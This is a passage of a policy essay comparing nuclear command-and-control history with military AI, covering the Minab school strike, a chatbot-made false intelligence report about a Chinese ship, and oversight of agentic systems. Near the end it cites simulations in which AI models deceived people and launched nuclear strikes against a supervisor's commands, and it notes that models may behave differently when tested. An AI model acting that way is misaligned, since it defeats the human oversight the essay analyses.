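Bloomberg later reported more direct evidence from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officers could have used the time saved to check each target for longer, or commanders could have used it to strike more targets.

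### The school at Minab

One of the first day's targets was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission found that two American cruise missiles hit it and killed 157 people, including 123 children. Early reports gave a toll of at least 175.

According to *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026), by 11 March the Pentagon had preliminarily attributed the strike to an American missile and a "targeting error". In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In September the UN mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission had written to Washington three times without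 getting a reply.

The explanation for the error still comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke to the press. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had set the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Maven then recommended it as a target, and some Central Command staff trusted the system's recommendations too much.

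There were other chances to catch the mistake. A June news report quoted by LampLighter (2026), in *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe*, mentions an analyst's remarks that others missed and intelligence systems that were not connected. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the missed information as a note that the site was a school. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their role. They might have provided a second check that did not depend on Maven.

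The timing suggests that the rush of the first day wasn't the cause. Shalev places the strike in the opening hour of the war, so officers had almost certainly chosen the target before the fighting began. Because it was a fixed building, they could have checked it beforehand.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign held humans responsible. That account is compatible with Bloomberg's. People failed to update the record, Maven repeated the mistake in a list of recommendations, and other people trusted the list. Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely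 find people for the work.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. The change addresses the kind of failure that Bloomberg's sources described, though it doesn't prove that the old version was defective.

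Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. Anthropic could not monitor the model after delivery, so its assurance about human approval is based on what others have told the company.

The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. By July it had not released the results and had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November to release the findings. They had published nothing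 by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

Lawmakers asked early on, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?", according to Military Times. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Cooper said humans approved the strike. His statement doesn't show that anyone verified the target, since humans could have approved the strike without looking at a recent picture of the building.

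### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an incorrect intelligence report. CNN first reported the episode on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The account relies on four unnamed sources, and later coverage mostly repeats it.

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

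Commanders treated the report as accurate. They launched aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". Officials could check whether the report was false, but the claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. Boarding the ship would at least have caused a serious dispute between two nuclear powers.

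The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Putting a chatbot's answer in the usual format makes it look as if somebody has already checked it, when on an analyst's screen it would have looked like something to check. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question their sources. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

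In June 1980, NORAD could dismiss a false missile warning within minutes because its sensors showed no attack, but the ship report had already combined its sources into a single conclusion.

People caught the error, so the episode offers some support for human review. The strength of that support depends on why they looked again, which Keating says is unknown. They may have been following a rule that required officials to check the original intelligence before any boarding, a safeguard others could copy, or the military may have been lucky that one official felt uneasy.

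CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no common standard for catching AI mistakes, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Organisations used different systems and safety procedures, so a commander could not assume that another unit had checked its reports the way his own staff would.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

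The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate".

The wording is vague because some decisions allow much less time than others. A ship's crew may have seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, while officers planning an attack on a building can often wait a day for a better photograph. One rule for both would be too slow for the crew or too lax for the planners. The United States made a similar argument to other governments in 2018, when it called "appropriate" a flexible term.

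But a flexible standard still needs a minimum, or nobody can tell when a commander has failed to meet it. The directive doesn't establish whether 86 seconds is enough to approve a strike on a building, or whether the officer must know how old the intelligence is. For fixed targets, the minimum might require the reviewer to see the date and source of the record, compare the record with a recent image, and have enough time and authority to reject the target, each of which an investigator could check afterwards.

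The directive would have done little in either Iranian episode even with a better definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual test for an autonomous weapon is whether it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Maven recommended targets but did not fire at them, and the analyst's chatbot wasn't part of a weapon.

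International wording has the same gap. UN experts discussing autonomous weapons have moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase leaves governments to decide what a given context requires.

Hepworth and colleagues propose moving further from direct control, with people commanding machines much as good officers command soldiers. They would state the purpose and limits of a mission and leave the machine to work out how to achieve it. This approach suits a robot that has to keep working after it loses its radio link. It would not have helped at Minab, because a record wrongly identified the school as a military site. An order to strike only military sites would have been sound, and Maven's recommendation would have appeared to follow it.

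Congress could set firmer rules by building on the Senate committee's 2026 text. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong limits in the 2027 defence act. But to cover Maven, lawmakers would have to regulate software that recommends targets as well as weapons that attack them.

### Software that chooses where to look

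Newer systems that use AI agents could make human approval harder to assess. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing tests could support such promises. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken. Two of these are that a system behaves the same way when someone repeats a test and that its possible inputs can be specified.

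One reason is that an agent helps determine what information it works from. An ordinary image classifier assesses the picture that someone gives it, but an agent can decide which databases to search, which results to follow up and what to keep in memory.

Suppose a commander asks an AI agent to watch a port for weapons shipments. At first it searches satellite images, shipping records and intercepted calls. The calls produce the most leads, so the agent stores that fact. A week later, it searches the calls first and no longer opens the shipping records. The commander still approves every action, but his information about the port now comes mainly from intercepted calls, and he won't see any evidence in the shipping records that would have cleared a vessel.

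In this invented example, nobody decided to let the agent choose which evidence counts. Its influence comes from a series of searches, and no official has signed anything that another official could review or revoke. Eisenhower's advance permission, by contrast, was a written text that his successors could revise.

Errors can also build up, because each search starts from the result of the previous one. An agent that scores 99 percent on a test of single answers will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82 percent of the time, if it is equally accurate at each step and its errors are independent.

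Hepworth and colleagues point out that every piece of information can influence a decision, whether or not it came from AI. Human staff officers also choose what to read and what to leave out. An agent is in one respect easier to supervise than a staff officer, because engineers can record every search it makes. But someone has to read those records, and an agent may produce far more than a staff can follow during operations.

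Richard and colleagues conclude that human oversight "cannot be assumed from the mere presence of an operator". They reviewed testing methods and did not measure how commanders behave, so their work gives a reason to doubt that human approval works but does not show how often it fails. Another reason for doubt is a Wharton study, cited by Defense One (2026), which found that people sometimes rely on a language model's judgement even when they know it is wrong.

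They suggest remedies that are narrower than the Pentagon's promises. Developers could limit an agent to a defined mission, test the whole sequence of steps instead of only the final answer, and enforce some limits in software while the agent runs. Test results would also expire, because an agent that remembers past work can change without an update. For the port, a simple limit would require a search of the shipping records before the agent could recommend boarding a ship.

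### The case for speed and precision

Supporters of military AI have a good argument that slower, fully human targeting also kills civilians. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after intelligence officers, working without AI and using outdated maps, mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. A system that compared every target with recent images and public maps might have prevented that attack, and perhaps the one on Minab.

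Speed can also protect people. If software finds a missile launcher before it fires, a quick strike may save people in the city it was aimed at. Faster routine work could free analysts to examine doubtful targets. Keating, who is critical of relying on human oversight, notes that more automation tends to reduce errors overall, though people account for a larger share of those that remain.

Precision helps much less when the target is wrong, because an accurate missile will reliably hit the wrong building. A lower error rate may not reduce total harm either. In a hypothetical example, older methods produce 10 wrongful strikes in every 1,000, and AI halves that to 5. If AI also lets a force carry out 3,000 strikes instead of 1,000, wrongful strikes rise from 10 to 15. AI would still reduce total harm if the faster campaign ended the war sooner and prevented enough other deaths.

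The Pentagon has not published the figures needed to settle the argument, including how many targets were wrong with and without Maven, how many civilians died in comparable strikes, and how many strikes commanders would have ordered without the software. One known mistake among 1,000 targets isn't enough to calculate an error rate unless someone has also checked the other 999.

It would also help to know how often officers rejected Maven's recommendations, but a very low rejection rate could mean either that the recommendations were excellent or that the officers didn't check them. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. The high acceptance rate was a warning sign in that case because the system was known to make errors.

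The Pentagon could create such a test itself by planting known errors in target files during exercises. Teams would review the files at different speeds, some with Maven and some without, and researchers would count the errors each team caught. One obvious file to include would have an old military label and a recent photograph of a school playground.

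## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The table compares the six Cold War cases with the three from recent years. The cost listed is the cost of the safeguard.

| Case | Who held authority | What pushed towards delegation | Safeguard | Its cost | How far the nuclear lesson carries to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody of the bomb | The president | Fear of surprise attack; crews' need to train | Civilians kept the bombs | Delay in an emergency | Well for gradual loss of control; poorly for possession, because people can copy models |
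| Eisenhower's advance permission | The president, and a few commanders if they couldn't reach him | Fear of decapitation | Written limits and approved commanders | Limits that might not fit the real crisis | Well for writing conditions; less well for trusting a model to follow them |
| Coded locks | The president, though any level of command could hold the codes | Bombs on allied aircraft and near the front | A code to arm the weapon | Money, and weapons that might not work in a war | Well for chips; poorly for copied models |
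| False alarms | The president over launch; Strategic Air Command over its own alerts | Bombers had minutes to escape | Checks against separate sensors | Extra equipment and some delay | Very well, if the second source is independent |
| Perimeter | Soviet leaders, until they activated it | Fear of decapitation; distrust of generals | Activation in advance, fixed conditions and a small crew | Possible failure to retaliate | Well for motives; less well for software that judges intentions |
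| Sole authority and refusal | The president alone | Speed, which favoured one decision-maker | Officers' duty to refuse illegal orders | A proper order might stall | Well for automated forces, though the record of refusals is thin |
| Human-only launch rule | National leaders | Faster weapons and vulnerable forces | Promises and a proposed American ban | No automatic retaliation | Directly for launch; barely for advice |
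| Anthropic and the Pentagon | The Pentagon over operations; Anthropic over training | Demand for "any lawful use" | Contract terms | Anthropic's exclusion from defence work | Poorly, because a company owns the model |
| War with Iran | Officers who approved targets | Many targets and a fast campaign | Human approval | Staff time | Well: reviewers need evidence from outside the system |

The lessons about people and procedures carry over best to AI. Those that depended on the bomb being an object that a government owned and could lock away carry over least.

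### Where the time pressure comes from

Officials gave up custody of nuclear weapons, signed advance permissions to use them and built Perimeter because they expected an attack to leave too little time for a normal decision. They could not change how long a missile took to arrive, but the enemy did not set the deadline for checking a fixed target such as the school at Minab.

At a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists in Washington, one panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomats and officials who talk to each other move more slowly and with more restraint (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026). *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that current AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. A few extra minutes may not help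 a leader who also has far more to read.

Some governments delegate to machines rather than officers partly because they distrust their generals. Time pressure doesn't explain the choice. In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, adds that the Soviet Union had no clear line of succession, so it built what he calls "an algorithmic form of pre-delegation". He suggests that a leader in that position might one day want an AI trained to decide as the leader would.

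The motive for automating nuclear retaliation did not end with the Cold War. North Korea stated in 2022 that if an attack endangers its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". The defence analyst Iskander Rehman quotes the statement in a November 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The statement doesn't establish that North Korea has built a system that can launch automatically.

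### Small steps and secrecy

Bombs passed from civilian to military hands through a series of small permissions. Participants in the Washington meeting feared a similar drift with software, which the Federation of American Scientists calls "function creep". Its policy options include "firebreaks", which would prevent an agency from moving a tool from support work to a riskier job without a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation. Truman's 1952 custody rule had no such requirement. Such drift can reverse, as it did when the United States fitted locks to its weapons and later ended advance permission, so one small step doesn't mean that the rest will follow.

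Secrecy made these changes harder to see, sometimes even for the people in charge. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the failed attempts to put atomic energy under international control between 1944 and 1951. It describes how American planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets in January 1946 and assumed they would need 196 bombs, including reserves. The United States had about seven at the end of that year, and staff officers weren't sure how they were allowed to use the bombs.

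General Groves, who controlled much of the secret information, could win arguments by telling opponents that they didn't know the facts. He convinced Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case properly. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

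Zaidi and Dafoe count openness as a difference between the two technologies, since much AI knowledge is public and international. Governments are much less open about how they use AI. The Pentagon has not published error rates for Maven, and outsiders can't read OpenAI's military contract. The secrecy lesson therefore applies to military AI even where the science is open. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy sometimes helps, because it lets leaders make conciliatory moves that a hawkish public would punish.

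### Do safeguards have to wait for a disaster?

Kennedy ordered coded locks 17 years after the first bombs, over the objections of the Joint Chiefs. NORAD changed its test messages only after they caused an alarm. People who had to use a new safeguard often feared that it would fail them in an emergency, sometimes with good reason.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe that nuclear governance was a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that AI rules won't require a similar catastrophe. In another background paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that AI will have a "Hiroshima moment". He expects it to improve step by step while companies and armed forces adopt it, more like the spread of electricity than the arrival of the bomb.

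The locks followed a visit by members of Congress to some badly guarded airfields, and NORAD made its repairs after false alarms that killed nobody. In both cases officials acted after a failure they could see, so Panda's forecast is less discouraging than it would be if only disasters produced safeguards. This strengthens the case for recording near misses with AI, because gradual change may otherwise give officials no single event to respond to.

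### Few bombs, many copies

Critics of the comparison usually begin with differences in the technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three objections. AI has uses across the economy. It has no ingredient like enriched uranium that a few states can withhold; advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them to China. And a country's first bomb changes its position at once, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually.

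Klyman and Piliero add that inspectors can watch for steps that are needed to make a bomb but not to run a peaceful reactor. Peaceful and harmful AI can't be separated this way, since a system that helps chemists find a drug could also help someone make a nerve agent. They report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

These are strong objections to copying the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but they matter much less to the question of who may give an order. A defence ministry still has to decide what its model may do without approval, no matter how many copies of that model other people have.

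Much of the scholarship on the nuclear analogy concerns the spread and regulation of AI, so the objections to the analogy do too. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and sorted them into four areas: the early governance of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of these areas is about who inside a government may order the use of force. Hatz left out works that only argued for extending existing agreements to AI weapons or military decision support, so her review can't show that the subject is neglected. Her findings still show that an objection to an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency may not apply to a lesson from Eisenhower's instructions.

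Tracking how a system is used is more urgent for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because AI has many uses. A ministry can give a model a new task overnight without buying anything, which was not possible with a stored bomb. An agency that monitors only its purchases could miss the change.

Private ownership weakens the precedent more seriously. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion. Several people at a meeting it held argued that references to the Manhattan Project hide that the American government is not the main builder of AI. Kennedy could order locks for nuclear weapons because the government owned the weapons. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, officials could only bargain, buy elsewhere or try to compel the company.

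### One order or thousands

A nuclear launch is a single, rare order, so governments can protect it with codes, aides and pairs of officers. An AI agent may take thousands of small actions a day. If it took 10,000 and a person needed one minute to approve each, the approvals would take 21 people eight hours, and those people would probably stop reading carefully long before the end.

A more practical arrangement would require human approval only for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo. If one action in 1,000 belongs in that group, a person has ten to examine each day and can give each one real attention. But someone, or some program, first has to sort all 10,000, a step the nuclear system never needed because nobody could mistake a launch order for routine work. If the sorting misses 1 percent of the actions that need approval, one will go through without it about every ten days.

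Small actions can also add up to a large one that nobody approved, as in the hypothetical case of the agent that stopped checking a port's shipping records. Nuclear procedures are a poor model for this problem because their safeguards apply at the point when someone decides whether to use a weapon.

Launch orders are rare, but AI agents act so often that an organisation can measure an agent's error rate within weeks by checking a random sample of its work. The measurement would be useful for routine tasks but would reveal little about how the agent would behave in its first real crisis.

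### Weapons without intentions

Nuclear weapons, unlike AI systems, have no behaviour of their own. Rehman argues in his Modern War Institute essay that nuclear security means controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise expect AI accidents to be harder to manage than nuclear ones, because bombs and power stations are not intelligent systems that adapt.

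The contrast with AI is smaller for the whole nuclear command system than for the bomb alone. That system has behaved in ways nobody intended, as when NORAD's routine line check produced a false report of an attack. Panda argues that the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age came largely from misperception, poor communication and the way organisations worked.

In 2019 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas compared AI with this wider system and drew three lessons from nuclear arms control: norms can slow the spread of weapons, organised groups of experts can help bring about agreements, and many military uses of AI will remain prone to the "normal accidents" that Perrow described. Maas concludes that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. His conclusion is a good reason to distrust the phrase on its own, but it does not prove that controls are useless, since government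 auditors considered NORAD's failures preventable.

The comparison fails when an AI model works against its instructions, because the coded locks on nuclear weapons never had to guard against the weapon itself trying to bypass them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations in which AI models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. The settings were artificial, but a warhead could not behave this way in any test.

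Inspection is harder for the same reason. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors checked a 1987 treaty by measuring neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Specialists have not agreed on an equivalent measurement for predicting what an AI model will do.

Human officers can also disobey, so some lessons from nuclear command still apply. The United States vets everyone who works with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. Panda wants similar checks on people who run military AI, partly because some users' behaviour has changed after interacting with such systems. Vetting the model itself would be different, because it has no life outside the tests for developers to investigate, and a capable model might recognise a test and change its behaviour.

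### What an imperfect comparison is good for

Some critics think the comparison does harm even when its users admit its limits. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's CISAC, objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and warns that this encourages the same all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

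Klyman and Piliero prefer to borrow from agreements that limit behaviour rather than technology. Their example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but accepted rules on dangerous manoeuvres. It is a good model for AI because a rule about conduct can still apply when the equipment changes. The agreement also dates from the Cold War, which suggests that the problem is less with using precedents from that period than with considering only those about nuclear weapons.

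Fujimoto and Benz defend the nuclear comparison on three grounds: the dangers are of similar size, the Cold War offers the longest record of hostile great powers building checks they could both trust, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. The second ground is the best. The researchers' familiarity with the ideas makes the comparison easier to explain but no more accurate.

Hatz defends the comparison more broadly. She finds that researchers use nuclear history to borrow concepts, learn what not to do and make bold proposals seem possible, and that none of these uses requires the technologies to be very similar. She also counts it as a lesson if a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Almost any comparison would be useful by that standard. A stricter test is whether nuclear history offers something that aviation or finance does not. It does for questions of authority, because it shows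 how governments prepared to delegate an irreversible use of force when they feared they would have no time to decide.

These decisions were also mostly domestic, and no government needed a treaty for any of the safeguards in the table. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

Sharing a safeguard with a rival is harder. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared coded-lock technology with the Soviet Union, and quote former White House official Jason Matheny on the need for an AI equivalent that a country would want its competitors to use. Jeffrey Ding's study of such exchanges, summarised by Hatz, found that sharing complex safety technology requires close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A simple rule about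 human approval would be easier to share than a method built into a country's best models.

### Did the controls work, or was it luck?

All of these lessons assume that the nuclear controls are worth learning from. Wellerstein, the historian of Truman's bomb policy, and the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas challenged that assumption in The Washington Post in August 2020, crediting luck rather than careful planning for the absence of nuclear disasters. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. The American Scholar's *Saved By Accident* describes how the historian Martin Sherwin rejected the familiar story of the Cuban missile crisis, in which careful leaders weighed the risks and compromised.

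The absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence that controls worked. In a hypothetical example, the annual chance of nuclear war is 0.1 percent with good controls and 1 percent with poor ones. A country would then have a 92 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 80 years with good controls and a 45 percent chance with poor ones. After 80 years without one, someone who initially thought good and poor controls equally likely should be only about 67 percent confident that the controls were good.

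Even that may be too generous, because of survivorship bias. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone who might later study the controls, anyone studying them would find that no war had happened, however good or bad the controls were. Philosophers disagree about how much this should reduce confidence in the controls. The effect is also partial, since many people would probably have survived most nuclear wars.

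Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear period as roughly a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They therefore recommend looking for evidence more in the decisions along the way than in the final outcome. For nuclear command, that means asking what stopped each false alarm from escalating and whether it would do so again.

Luck is a less convincing explanation for the absence of accidental nuclear explosions. Arms Control Wonk (2019) describes an accident in Arkansas in September 1980, when a worker dropped a nine-pound socket down a missile silo and punctured a fuel tank. The resulting explosion threw off the silo's 740-ton cover, and the nine-megaton warhead landed outside without detonating. None of the many other serious accidents caused a nuclear explosion either.

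The record supports confidence in the design of warheads much more than confidence in the way leaders handled crises, because there were many more accidents than crises. If 30 accidents had each carried a 10 percent risk of a nuclear explosion, the chance of avoiding an explosion every time would have been 4 percent, so a clean record would suggest that the real risk was lower. If three crises had each carried a 10 percent risk of war, the chance of avoiding war would have been 73 percent, so a clean record would be much weaker evidence of a lower risk.

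Writers can also exaggerate the role of luck by accepting every story of a near miss. One such story is that General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, had advance permission to use nuclear weapons. The claim rests on a draft instruction that nobody signed or sent, and *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas) concludes that he probably had no such permission.

The same caution applies when a developer or a ministry reports a year without a serious AI accident. The report means little unless it also includes how often something went wrong and what stopped it each time. Ten errors that an independent check caught would be better evidence that a safeguard works than a year in which nothing tested it.
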